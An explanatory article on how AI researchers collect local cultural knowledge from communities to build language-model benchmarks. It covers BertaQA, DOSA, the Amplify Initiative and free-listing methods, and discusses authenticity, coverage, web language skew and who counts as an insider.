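# Community-sourced local knowledge in AI evaluation: authenticity, coverage and consent

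## What is community-sourced local knowledge, and why do AI tests need it?

Community-sourced local knowledge is information about a place or a way of life that researchers collect directly from the people who live there, such as what they cook and wear, which festivals they keep, how a local service works, and what neighbours call a landmark. AI researchers use it mainly to build tests for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, mostly from the web. Much of what people know about daily life never appears online, so a test assembled from the web has no questions about it.

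A Basque trivia quiz once included a medium-difficulty question about the second name of the first blast furnace of Altos Hornos de Vizcaya, a Basque steelmaker. The answer is the Maria Angeles furnace. In *BERTAQA*, Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2024) report that they searched the web for this answer and did not find it.

Suppose someone builds a test of AI models on Basque industrial history using only web sources. The builder takes founding dates, mergers and locations from existing pages and turns them into questions with checkable answers. The furnace's other name never comes up, yet the finished test looks complete. If a retired steelworker suggested the name, the builder would probably have to drop it for lack of a source.

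*Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found that 362 questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, concern the Global South, or 8.4% of the set. Of these, 128 are about Colombia, and 117 of those ask when a municipality was founded, a cluster traced to a single rater. Without the Colombian questions, the share falls to 5.4%. Founding dates are easy to look up and grade, but they are a poor guide to what residents know about their town.

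People compare AI models using benchmarks such as SimpleQA, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The furnace's name is an example of long-tail knowledge, the many facts that few people know or that people rarely write down. Such knowledge need not be old or remote. In a trial of *Knoll* (2025), a system for adding knowledge to language models, students said that much of what they knew about their own university came from friends and a campus-only app, neither of which a model can access.

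Many tests of local knowledge start from cultural artifacts, which are named things that members of a culture recognise as theirs, such as a dish, a garment, a festival or a landmark. Any collection of artifacts should be judged on its authenticity and coverage. Authenticity is the degree to which people in the group really know or practise the thing and would describe it the way the collection does. Insiders often explain things through references they share. *DOSA* (2024), a dataset of artifacts from Indian subcultures, gives the example of people who refer to the city of Benaras through the film *Don*, where a formal description would name the Kashi Vishwanath Temple. Coverage is the share of the relevant local knowledge that the collection contains. Coverage is harder to measure than authenticity because nobody has the full list.

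### Where test items come from

The cheapest way to collect local knowledge is to extract it from the web or from a knowledge base, a store of facts in a form that programs can read. The usual choice is Wikidata, which volunteers edit. A program starts from a country and follows labelled links to its dishes, festivals or landmarks. The result has the same gaps as Wikidata, and knowledge can also lose meaning when it is entered there. In interviews for *Data Work in Memory Institutions* (2025), museum and library staff said that Wikidata's categories fit Indigenous artifacts badly, and one warned that an object's record can lose its local context and its personal and spiritual history.

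A builder can also ask a language model to write the items. This costs almost nothing and works for any country, but models invent plausible things that do not exist.

Experts, such as teachers, curators and exam writers, are slower and more reliable. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) tested models on more than 5,000 questions from official Basque examinations in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*. But there are few experts, and an examination covers what an institution has decided to teach.

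The remaining source is the community's own members, who in community sourcing act as contributors and supply the content themselves. Most crowdsourcing instead splits a task among many people recruited through an open call or a paid platform, whether or not they belong to the group concerned. Community sourcing takes the most time and money per item, but it is the only one of these sources that can supply knowledge nobody has written down.

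The people who supply a test's content may not be the people its scores are meant to represent. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, call the first group "source users" and the second "target users". They examined the documentation of 16 evaluation resources. All 16 gave usable information about where the content came from, but none gave usable information about the people or settings the results were meant to inform.

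### Why a model cannot write the whole test

Using a model to generate test items has a flaw that better prompting does not remove. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the people of a region would recognise 1,000 dishes as theirs and a model has learned about 300 of them. A researcher asks the model for test items and gets 240 names, 40 of them made up. The researcher writes questions about the 200 real dishes and gives the test to the same model, which does very well. A second model that had learned 900 of the dishes would do about equally well. The scores would not show the difference between the two models because the test leaves out the 700 dishes the first model had not learned.

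Researchers can get rarer items from a model by listing the ones they already have and asking for others. This works only until the 300 run out, after which the model can only repeat items or invent them.

The usual safeguard is a panel of validators, people from the culture who judge whether each item is correct. In the example, they remove the 40 invented dishes, which raises authenticity from 83% to 100%. Coverage stays at 200 of 1,000 dishes. A validator who notices that a common soup is missing can't add it, because the form only accepts a yes or no for each listed dish. If the form let validators add missing dishes, they would become contributors, and the project would be doing community sourcing.

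A model-written list of local topics can still support hard questions if someone who knows the topics writes them, since a model may correctly list a festival without knowing what people eat there. Using one model to write the test and a different one to take it helps less than it seems to. Etxaniz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.844 between models' scores on Basque topics and their scores on general topics, and they suspect that developers balance local and global training material in roughly the same way. This doesn't prove that the models miss the same facts, but it gives little reason to expect one model to fill another's gaps. Web search can fill some gaps, but only with what is on the web.

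Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*. They had already used Wikidata and a model, but asking people in nine countries still added roughly 200 new items for each topic. How much the circularity matters for a given culture depends on how much of its life is online.

### How unevenly the web covers languages and places

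English was the language of 49.5% of websites in mid-August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Its share of pages is lower. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports 40.6% for English and 0.65% for Arabic in the July 2026 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and a common source of training text.

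*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares languages' shares of Common Crawl pages, from a slightly earlier count, with their shares of the world's speakers. The last column here divides the page share by the speaker share, so a value of 1 would mean that the two are equal.

| Language | Share of pages (%) | Share of speakers (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
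| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but makes up only 0.010% of Common Crawl, according to *M-GATE* (2026), which puts this down to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet. Counting text by language can therefore understate how much local knowledge is online, since a Filipino recipe may well be written in English.

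For many smaller languages, the number of web pages overstates how much is written about local life. *FineWeb2* (2025) is a collection of web text in 1,868 pairings of a language with a script. In 70% of those pairings, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, and most of that is Bible text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the same collection to state media, along with 8.3% of the Turkmen and 6.8% of the Khmer. Translated scripture and government newspapers are real text in the language, but they are unlikely to explain how a family prepares for a wedding.

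Coverage is also skewed by place. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, analysed the entries for 6.5 million people. Western Europe and North America have 14% of the world's population but about 53% of the statements about citizenship. Only 2.5% of the birthplaces that Kronk could classify are rural, against a global baseline of 27.4%. The rural figure is uncertain because most entries have no usable birthplace and villages without coordinates are hard to classify, but those problems alone don't explain so wide a gap. Entries also differ in depth. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on Wikidata's gaps, cites an analysis in which Western artworks had nine times as many statements as non-Western ones. Part of the reason for the skew is who writes the entries. Anusha Alikhan of the Wikimedia Foundation told SciDev.Net, for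 its article *African science and tech missing from Wikipedia*, that 2% of Wikipedia's editors are from Africa.

Nayeem and Rafiei found that how often a country appears in the captions of five large image collections correlates with its share of world GDP (0.78 on average). *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) reports that South America supplies less than 2% of the images in English-captioned datasets but 26.4% of those with Spanish captions. Some of what looks absent from the web is therefore absent only from the English part of it. Test builders can recover that much by reading more languages, but they have to get the rest from people.

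### BertaQA: a good general score over a weak local one

The quiz with the furnace question became BertaQA, a set of 4,756 multiple-choice questions, each available in Basque and English. About half are on local topics, such as the birthplace of a Basque pelota champion, and the rest are on global topics, such as who wrote the music for the James Bond films. Both halves come from the same quiz sources, which makes them easier to compare fairly than local and global questions usually are.

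In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, answered 91.7% of the global questions correctly in English and 72.2% of the local ones. The gap in knowledge is wider than the gap in scores, because each question has three options and a guess is right a third of the time. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score s is k + (1 − k)/3, which gives k = 1.5s − 0.5. Under this simple assumption, GPT-4 Turbo knew about 88% of the global answers and 58% of the local ones.

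The researchers also tested Llama 2 70B, an open model, before and after further training on Basque text. Its local score in English rose by 13.5 points and its global score fell by 4.1. A team that tested only global questions would have concluded that the Basque training had made the model worse, and might have discarded the version that served Basque users better. This is the strongest practical reason to test local knowledge separately.

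The gap has since narrowed. In the Basque version, Claude 3 Opus had scored 90.9% on global questions and 71.3% on local ones. A year later, Sainz and colleagues reported 93.5% and 80.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken. They also raised the local score of a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters from 53.5% to 77.7% by training it on Basque text and English instructions, although Common Crawl contains about a thousand times as much English as Basque. Small models still show a wide gap. *Latxa Qwen3.5 4B*, a model card from HiTZ, the Basque research centre behind this work, reports that the original Qwen3.5-4B scored 65.1% on global questions and 40.7% on local ones. After the correction for guessing, that local score is equivalent to knowing about one local answer in nine. Basque training raised it to 62.8%.

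BertaQA covers only local knowledge that someone had written up, because its questions came from public websites, which have since disappeared. It shows that models can be weak even on local knowledge that reached the web, but not how they do on knowledge that never did.

### What asking people brings with it

Asking the community gives access to that missing part, but it raises questions about whether the knowledge is authentic, how much of it the collection covers, and on what terms people supply it. All three problems arose when Sainz and colleagues invited the Basque-speaking public to compare chatbots for two weeks. About 1,680 people took part, writing their own prompts and choosing the better of two answers. They gave opinions rather than facts, but a project collecting local knowledge would face the same problems.

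Prizes for activity brought in more people, but some clicked through as fast as they could to win, and the organisers had to find and ban them. Most participants had a university degree and spoke Basque natively or very well, so the results are weaker evidence of what other Basque speakers would have asked. According to a notice on the site, the team would publish the prompts, answers and preferences under CC0, a licence that gives up all rights in the material, and taking part counted as permission. In return, participants got a raffle entry. These terms seem fair enough for a question like the sample prompt in the instructions, which was about how to make a potato omelette, but it is much less clear that one person can agree to them for a ceremony or a remedy that a whole community regards as its own.

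## How do researchers draw out knowledge that people have never written down?

Anthropologists have long drawn out unwritten knowledge through free listing, an interview in which people name everything they can think of in a category, such as fruits or illnesses. People usually leave out things they know. According to Brewer (2002), in *Supplementary Interviewing Techniques to Maximize Output in Free Listing Tasks*, they forget some items and don't always understand that the interviewer wants a complete list.

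When people are asked to list what they know, they tend to name famous things. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (Weller, Vickers and colleagues, 2018) analysed 28 sets of interviews on topics from birds to bad words. When 33 people listed fruits, 97% named apples and 97% named oranges. Most topics also had a long tail of items that only one or two people mentioned. These rarely mentioned items matter more for testing AI models, because the knowledge that the web lacks is mostly found among them. Nearly everyone would name a region's best-known festival, but a large model's training data probably already describes it many times.

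Short survey forms capture less of what people know. Weller and colleagues called an item salient if at least a fifth of a sample of 20 people named it. Ten people who listed all they could usually supplied about 95% of a topic's salient items. When the researchers cut each list to three answers, ten people supplied 53%. Rarer items were lost more often. On the topic of scary things, ten full lists contained 102 different items and ten shortened ones contained 18. The setting also seems to matter. When asked what mothers do, 50 people interviewed face to face gave roughly 30 answers each, while 55 people online gave 18.

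Memory also biases what people report. De Sousa, Soldati and colleagues (2016), in *Information Retrieval during Free Listing Is Biased by Memory*, asked 96 adults in a village in north-eastern Brazil which medicinal plants they knew. On average, people named about nine plants and had used, or seen someone use, about seven of them. Plants used in the past year came up more often in the first half of a list than in the second (2.9 against 2.4). The difference is small, but it suggests that people are more likely to leave out a remedy last used decades ago.

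The villagers had a clear topic, but someone asked to describe "your culture" must first decide what counts, and is likely to leave out whatever everyone nearby does without thinking. *Considerations for Collecting Freelists in the Field* (2005) warns that free listing works badly for broad topics and recommends narrowing the topic through successive lists. A researcher might ask for festivals, then for the dishes at one festival, then for what goes wrong when a beginner cooks them.

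Brewer also recommends asking "what else?", reading people's lists back to them, and using the items they have named as cues for more. None of these requires the interviewer to know the subject. Weller and colleagues cite a gain of roughly 50% from repeating earlier answers and asking for more.

### Games that collect knowledge

Some researchers prompt people through games with a purpose, which produce useful data as people play them. An early example was the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish built to describe pictures on the web (*Labeling Images with a Computer Game*). Two players who cannot communicate see the same image and type words until they both enter the same one, which becomes a label for the image.

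Players of the ESP Game do best by typing whatever a stranger would type. To draw out less obvious labels, the game gives some images "taboo words" that players may not use (von Ahn, 2006, *Games with a Purpose*). Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic found in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that the game still encouraged obvious labels, and that a program could often predict them from the labels an image already had. A game that rewards agreement can therefore reproduce the bias of a free list. For example, two people who scored points for naming the same local dish would both name the famous one.

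### DOSA: a survey, a guessing game and a second request

*DOSA* avoided this problem by setting the answer before the game began. It started with an open survey on Karya, an Indian platform that pays people for data tasks. Respondents named artifacts from their own state, which produced a list of 267.

Pairs of people from the same state then played a version of Taboo, a party game in which one player describes a word to another without saying it. One player saw the name of an artifact and gave at most five clues, with no synonyms allowed. The other had two guesses.

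One artifact in the collection is the jappi, a broad conical hat from Assam. In a round invented here for illustration, the describer can't say "hat", so she says that farmers take it into the fields when it rains, that craftsmen weave it from bamboo and palm leaf, that hosts give a decorated one to an honoured guest, and that dancers carry it at Bihu, an Assamese festival. Her partner first guesses the gamosa, a woven cloth that hosts also give to guests, then reconsiders the clues about rain and bamboo and correctly guesses the jappi. To test a model, the researchers give it the clues and ask it to name the artifact.

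Neither player can win by switching to a more famous object, so the describer can only find better clues. The best clue is one that people from the same state recognise at once, like the film reference to Benaras, so descriptions stay close to the way insiders talk. But describers include only what helps someone guess, so they will usually leave out how to weave a jappi or when it would be rude to wear one.

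After playing, people could propose more artifacts. They added 348, which brought the total to 615 from 260 participants. Players from Assam added 56, while players from Delhi added none. The paper reports 19 subcultures but has data for only 18 states.

The researchers tested four models from 2023. The table shows the share of artifacts each model named correctly, with each state weighted by its number of artifacts.

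| Model | Artifacts from the survey (%) | Artifacts added after the game (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57 | 29 |
| PaLM 2 | 51 | 14 |
| Llama 2 | 38 | 12 |
| Falcon | 7 | 2 |

Developers replaced all four models long ago, so these scores don't show how current models perform, but they are still good evidence about collection methods. GPT-4 scored about 41% on all 615 artifacts, but it would have scored 57% if the researchers had stopped after the survey. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 also scored nearly the same on the survey artifacts, while GPT-4 scored twice as high as PaLM 2 on the later ones.

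*SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a much larger test of Indian culture, used written sources instead. Its 40 annotators wrote 21,853 questions from Wikipedia and from travel, culture and news sites. GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, answered 87% correctly. That figure can't be compared with DOSA's because *SANSKRITI*'s questions come with four answer options and DOSA's have none.

DOSA is far too small to be an inventory of Indian culture. *DIWALI* (2025), a larger list of Indian cultural items, shows this with a task in which models adapt maths problems for Indian readers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.494 when the researchers matched its output against the DIWALI list, and no more than 0.016 when they used DOSA's. A model can evidently mention many Indian items that are not among DOSA's 615.

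### Why the later artifacts were harder

The DOSA researchers attribute the drop to priming, meaning that playing the game led people to think of less famous artifacts. This is plausible, since a player who has just spent several minutes thinking about a rain hat may well remember a fishing basket.

A simpler explanation is that the survey had already collected the famous items, so anything new in a second round would be less famous on average, whether people played a game or filled in another form. Reminders, rather than play, may also have helped people think of new items. A game built on the survey's artifacts shows players other people's answers, much as Brewer's interviewers read a list back.

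The mix of states also changed. Maji and colleagues found that models did worse on north-eastern states such as Tripura than on Delhi, and 56 of the 348 later artifacts came from Assam, which is also in the north-east. But the change in states can explain only a small part of the drop. Even if GPT-4 had missed all 56, its score on the other 292 would have been about 35%, still far below 57%. Vaguer clues could also have lowered the scores.

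An experiment could separate these explanations. One group would answer the survey question again, a second would hear the earlier answers read out, and a third would play the game. Other residents would then guess from everyone's clues, to check that no group's descriptions were worse. The result would matter for budgets, because reading out a list is cheaper than arranging for pairs of people to play, though the game would still have the advantage of producing descriptions as well as names. Whichever explanation is right, test builders should ask more than once and report scores on the later items separately.

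### The Amplify Initiative: questions from local professionals

A list of artifacts leaves out most of what people worry about, believe or get wrong. To capture this, Google's Amplify Initiative recruited nurses, teachers, bankers, lawyers, religious leaders and other professionals to write adversarial queries, which are questions likely to draw a harmful or unsafe answer from a chatbot. *Amplify Initiative* (van Liemt, Baguma and colleagues, 2025) describes this pilot with Makerere University in Uganda and partners in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi and Nigeria.

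The team first chose subject areas, such as health and education, and listed topics for each, drawing largely on classifications from bodies such as the World Health Organization. It then trained 259 people in workshops and through an Android app. Only people who had finished the training could open the app's writing page, and the app warned them when a question was off the subject or too similar to an existing one. Writers labelled each question with its topic, the kind of risk, such as misinformation, and the social group it concerned. A round of writing usually lasted two to four weeks. In total, 155 people contributed 8,091 questions in seven languages, though more than 60% were in English.

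One Ugandan question mentions the belief that older Basoga men avoid chronic disease by brushing their teeth with charcoal every day. Another describes a man in northern Uganda who refuses treatment for depression because he regards it as a woman's disease and thinks someone has bewitched him. The charcoal claim is false, so a list of local facts would leave it out, but a chatbot that gives health advice in Uganda still needs to recognise it. The questions average 58 words, which is long enough to include the family details, rumours and half-believed explanations that come with a real request.

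The method captures what professionals have heard from the people they serve and what they can imagine those people asking. A nurse knows the fears of many patients but may never meet those who avoid clinics. Experienced practitioners were hard to recruit because they were busy, and the younger ones who replaced them wrote slightly weaker questions. Van Liemt and colleagues found that their fixed topics fitted health care poorly because traditional practices shape when and where people seek treatment. They also observed that many participants would have been more comfortable speaking than writing. Some participants in Uganda worried about the consequences of writing questions about sexual orientation. A topic that everyone knows about can therefore be missing from such a collection because it is dangerous to raise.

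### Collective Narrative Grounding: records made from stories

Gao, Yousufi and Thebault-Spieker (2026) started with speech in *Collective Narrative Grounding*, holding three workshops at a university in Atlanta with 24 residents aged 18 to 55. Each workshop began around a paper-covered table with a satellite image of the neighbourhood projected onto it. Participants traced the map and marked places that mattered to them, which gave everyone an easy task before anyone had to tell a story.

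The facilitators told participants that they were the experts on the neighbourhood. They began with favourite places rather than problems, and asked for events rather than opinions. For example, a facilitator would ask about someone's last visit to an area and what happened there, instead of asking how good public transport was. Others at the table could then add to the story or dispute it.

One participant described leaving a festival in the park after rain and walking home for almost an hour in muddy boots, without proper sidewalks. Few people would name missing sidewalks if asked for local knowledge, but this participant mentioned them because they were part of a bad evening. Among these projects, having people recount what happened to them is the best way to draw out ordinary facts, because they may mention things they don't think of as knowledge.

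Turning the stories into data took four steps:

1. The researchers transcribed the recordings word for word.
2. Software divided the transcripts into separate stories, and researchers and community members checked the divisions.
3. Each story became a record with a pseudonym for the teller, a time, a place on the map, the full text and a list of the factual claims in it.
4. The records went back to the community, whose members could correct, withdraw or redact them.

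A record also shows whether the community has verified or disputed the story, and links to other stories that support or contradict it. These details make up the story's provenance, the account of where it came from and what has happened to it since.

Some meaning can still get lost when software reduces a story to claims. One participant described how people at another university reacted to hearing about life downtown, ten minutes away, and said "there's this idea that you can't go there after 8pm". The participant was disagreeing with this reputation, but a careless extraction would record that downtown is unsafe at night. Keeping the full text beside the claim lets a reader catch the mistake, but only if the program using the record retrieves both. Protecting privacy also means losing detail, because the particulars that make a story useful can identify the person who told it.

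Gao and colleagues wrote 20 questions based on the workshops and put them to GPT-5. It answered 4 fully correctly, 12 partly or vaguely, and 3 wrongly, with one unaccounted for. In most of the cases where it failed, the residents' stories contained the missing facts. This is close to inevitable when the questions come from the same workshops. The researchers did not report giving GPT-5 the stories to see whether its answers improved. The result therefore shows that residents supplied facts a strong model lacked, but not how much the records would help a working chatbot.

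Researchers have broader evidence that missing knowledge is the main problem. They classified 1,000 wrong answers to LocalBench, a set of 14,782 questions about US counties, and attributed 76.7% to gaps in facts, misread culture, confused geography or outdated information. This supports collecting local knowledge, but it is weaker support for collecting stories in particular, because LocalBench draws on official statistics and local news as well as online discussions.

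### How many people to ask

DOSA gathered about 2.4 artifacts per participant, and the Amplify pilot gathered about 52 questions per author. The Atlanta workshops averaged eight people. These numbers don't show how many people would have been enough. The usual rule is to stop when new people mostly repeat what others have said, but this can mislead.

Weller and colleagues calculated how many people researchers would need to interview before each additional person added less than one new item. With full lists, the median was 75 people, with a range from 15 to 194 depending on the topic. With three answers per person, the median fell to 16, because the shorter lists contained fewer items and so seemed complete sooner. A team whose form has only three answer boxes may see the same festivals repeated after about two dozen replies and conclude too soon that it has covered the region.

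Weller and colleagues recommend getting more from each person, and they consider the most salient items a better target than a complete list. The first recommendation suits test builders better than the second, because they need the items that few people mention. Long conversations with a few people will reach those items sooner than short forms sent to many. But they also give each participant more influence over what the collection presents as local, so the choice of participants matters a great deal.

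## Who can speak for a local culture?

Before collecting anything, researchers have to decide who counts as a member of the group. They usually ask people how they identify, where they have lived, what their first language is or which country they come from. Sometimes they ask a local organisation to find suitable people. All of these methods give wrong results in fairly common cases.

### Eligibility rules and whom they let in

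Projects differ considerably in whom they accept as a local. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a test of everyday knowledge in 16 countries and regions, sought native speakers who came from the place and had spent more than half their lives there. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (2024), a photograph-based test, accepted natives of a country and anyone who had lived there for 18 years. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) required only five years' residence out of the past 15. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) was much stricter, requiring native speakers with good English, a secondary education, ten years' residence and two native parents living in the country. *Jury Duty* (2026) relied on self-identification, along with fluency in the language and at least ten hours a week on the country's social media.

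The table shows how these rules apply to three invented people. The emigrant left Ethiopia at 25 and has lived in London for the 16 years since. The immigrant is an Italian who moved to Ethiopia at 30 and has stayed for ten years. The farmer has never lived outside Ethiopia, left school at 14, speaks no English and doesn't use the internet.

| Rule from | Emigrant | Immigrant | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
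| Myung and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* | Yes | No | Yes |
| *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* | No | Yes | Yes |
| *LLMs as Cultural Archives* | If both parents still live there | No | No |
| *Jury Duty* | If she follows Ethiopian social media | If he identifies as Ethiopian and is fluent | No |

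The right choice depends on the question. The emigrant is better to ask about children's games, and the immigrant probably knows more about how to get a phone contract today. The farmer probably knows the most that isn't on the web, but two of the rules exclude him for reasons unrelated to his knowledge of local life, and the other rules would rarely reach him. The photograph test looked for contributors on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and all its text is in English. DOSA also required English.

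First language is a good guide to whether someone can judge wording. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) used first language and professional language expertise to choose the people who decided whether test questions needed cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. But people who share a language can live in very different societies. If language were the only criterion, a Korean speaker from Seoul could answer for Pyongyang. Myung and colleagues treated the two Koreas separately, and GPT-4's scores for them differed by almost 32 percentage points, which a single score for Korean would have hidden.

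A community organisation could find the farmer when an online form could not. But it may put forward its own leaders and overlook young people, critics or members who have moved away. The right to choose spokespeople also doesn't necessarily give it the right to consent for the group. A looser version of this approach is to work through local researchers, as Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) did for *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, when they held workshops on AI-generated images with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. The local researchers advised them on which social divisions mattered in each country. Hindus, for example, are a minority in Pakistan and Sri Lanka but not in India.

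### Insiders who do not know

A university student from Addis Ababa could pass all five tests in the table without knowing how people in a village two hours away hold a funeral. The ten annotators for *Jury Duty* were all between 24 and 30, and the researchers recruited them through university-affiliated groups. The researchers chose this narrow age range to keep generational differences out of the results, but as a result we can infer little about how older people would have answered.

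People from the same culture may agree with one another only because they are alike in other ways. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), people judged AI-generated images of their own cultures. Agreement was high in the Irish and Pakistani groups, each made up of women of similar age. The South Korean group disagreed about which images were demeaning, possibly because its members differed in age.

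The simplest protection is to let people say that they don't know. Myung and colleagues offered this option and replaced each such reply with someone else's answer. In seeking five valid answers per question, they also received about one "I don't know". The average ranged from 0.4 in South Korea to 1.9 in Northern Nigeria. All the respondents had met a demanding residence rule, except some who answered for North Korea.

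The option helps only if people recognise the limits of their knowledge. At Qadri and colleagues' Pakistani workshop, one participant described how people in Skardu, a northern town, celebrate the spring festival of Nauroz for ten days and compete to see whose egg breaks first. Another celebrated it with music and sports. A third had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. A rule based on nationality would count all three as insiders, but if the third had been the only validator for Pakistan, she might have rejected a true account of the festival.

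Instructions to contributors can exclude minorities in the same way. *Macaron* (2026) had two native speakers per culture write reasoning questions and told them to avoid trivia that most locals would not know. This rule keeps out obscure facts that are hard to check, but it could also exclude a minority's new year if most people in the country know nothing about it. To cover minorities, a project has to recruit them as contributors in their own right and let them judge one another's answers.

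### A people divided by a border

Nationality is least useful for identifying who can speak for a culture when the community extends into another country. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026) studies nine such communities along China's south-western border. One is called Hani in China and Akha in Thailand. China's official classification, which dates from the 1950s, sorts the population into 56 groups whose names and boundaries don't always match the ones these communities use.

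The researchers asked models yes-or-no questions about cross-border ties and separately asked for open descriptions. In one case, a model confirmed that the Hani and Akha share a culture but denied any cross-border connection when describing that culture. The researchers found this kind of single-country account in 10.1% of GPT-5.1's English answers and 62.6% of DeepSeek-V3.2's Chinese ones. Descriptions scored only slightly higher when the model had answered the matching factual question correctly, averaging 8.50 rather than 8.35 on a scale from 4 to 12.

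A language model gave these scores, so Sun and colleagues needed people to check them. At first they accepted anyone who belonged to the community or had training in ethnology, the comparative study of peoples. But they found that belonging to the community did not reliably mean that someone knew the cross-border facts in the questions. A person can know their own community's customs well without knowing its historical or linguistic ties to people in the next country. For the final round, the researchers required both membership and training.

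This was observed during recruitment, not tested in an experiment, but it makes sense for questions about history and language. It would be a poor rule for a project about cooking, because few good cooks have studied ethnology. Training also brings annotators closer to the published literature, which already supplied the standard in this study. Each annotator scored answers using a reference card that the lead author had compiled from ethnographic, historical and linguistic publications. The cards made up for gaps in an annotator's knowledge, but they left little room for local knowledge that the publications lacked or had wrong. Each community had only one annotator, who scored 16 answers, so nobody else from the community could disagree.

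### What someone who has left can say

Myung and colleagues could not find enough people who met their residence rule for North Korea. In *North or South?*, Park, Song and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,765 questions about the country's language, society and official doctrine, and asked defectors to check them. They considered ordinary crowdsourcing unsuitable for such a small and sensitive group, so they approached defectors and North Korea researchers they knew, and a community liaison passed on the call for reviewers. The reviewers were four defectors, some of them former teachers, and one specialist in North Korean studies.

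Recruiting through personal contacts can reach people who would not answer an advertisement from strangers. It also limits the search to people those contacts know, who may have left in the same years or come from the same area. With four reviewers, one shared background could affect much of the test.

People who have left a country can speak more reliably about things that change slowly. A former physics teacher can still judge whether a question sounds like a North Korean textbook, especially when the textbooks in the study date from 2010 to 2012, but is less reliable on how clinics work this year. Park and colleagues included 675 questions about such matters. One asks what happens to someone who prays before a meal, and the North Korean answer is that the person is branded a reactionary and watched. They warn that these answers rest on testimony from people who chose to take part, and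 may have been affected by region, class and faulty memory. People who were badly treated may also be more likely to leave, so their accounts could be true without being typical.

When an answer varied by period, region or class, the team reviewed the question and revised or dropped it. A multiple-choice question needs one right answer, but dropping questions whose answers vary also removes evidence of how North Koreans' lives differ. Recording roughly when and where each reviewer had lived in North Korea would preserve some of that evidence, provided the details did not identify anyone.

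The same problem affects emigrants from open countries. One Indian participant in the workshops held by Qadri and colleagues objected to images of Punjabi women with covered heads. She said her mother and grandmother had covered their heads, but she no longer saw women do so even in villages. Someone who had emigrated in her grandmother's time might have approved the same images.

Telling a model to answer as an insider does not make it a substitute for one. When Park and colleagues asked 14 models to answer as citizens born and raised in North Korea, the models' average accuracy on the North Korean answers fell from 70% to 63%. In most of the new errors, the models switched to the South Korean answer.

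### Do outsiders judge differently?

Insiders are hard to define and find, so researchers may consider asking outsiders instead. In *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) tested how much the judges' location matters. They showed people real photographs and AI-generated images of six ordinary things, such as cars, cooking pots and plates of food. They collected more than 65,000 annotations and, after removing careless work, kept judgments from 20 people in Africa, 17 in Europe and 23 in Southeast Asia. For each of 6,600 images in one of the two tasks, one person from each region said where the object and the background could have come from.

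Residents were more likely than outsiders to say that a real photograph looked like their region. The difference often came from pictures with few distinctive features, such as a plain bag. Overall results for generated images were more mixed, but outsiders often accepted exaggerated images that residents rejected, such as simple cooking pots for Southeast Asia, meat-and-potato meals for Europe, and rural scenes with rudimentary infrastructure for Africa. In a survey of 23 annotators, one person in Europe mentioned undeveloped houses as a sign of Africa, and one in Southeast Asia expected European places to be "classy or elegant".

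So outsiders acting as validators might remove ordinary items and keep stereotypes. The evidence for this is only suggestive. The finding about exaggerated images comes from selected examples and the survey, without a percentage for how often it happened. Each image also had only one judge per region, so some disagreements may reflect differences between individuals rather than places. The regions were so large that an Egyptian counted as a resident when judging a picture of Nigeria.

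Later work is consistent with this result but does not repeat the test. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions annotators read in posts with those of the people who wrote them, and annotators from the author's own group did slightly but significantly better. In *Back to the Communities*, South Koreans said that many images of their country looked more like television dramas than real life, but the study had no outside group for comparison. Participants in Qadri and colleagues' workshops expected outsiders to mistake stereotypes for accurate portrayals, and one Pakistani participant admitted to having a biased view of Africa.

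Hall and colleagues recommend asking both residents and outsiders, because an image that outsiders accept and residents reject is probably a stereotype. Outsiders are useful for this comparison, but they should not decide whether an item is authentic.

### Countries as cultures, and the cost of smaller units

Most of the rules above define an insider by country. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) object that this treats political borders as cultural ones. They analysed 20 hand-picked cultural benchmarks and judged that six, including BLEnD, used the nation as a stand-in for culture. Another of the six, SeaExam, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. They also judged that 16 of the 20 let a few annotators represent a whole group, and so lost differences of class, gender, generation and religion.

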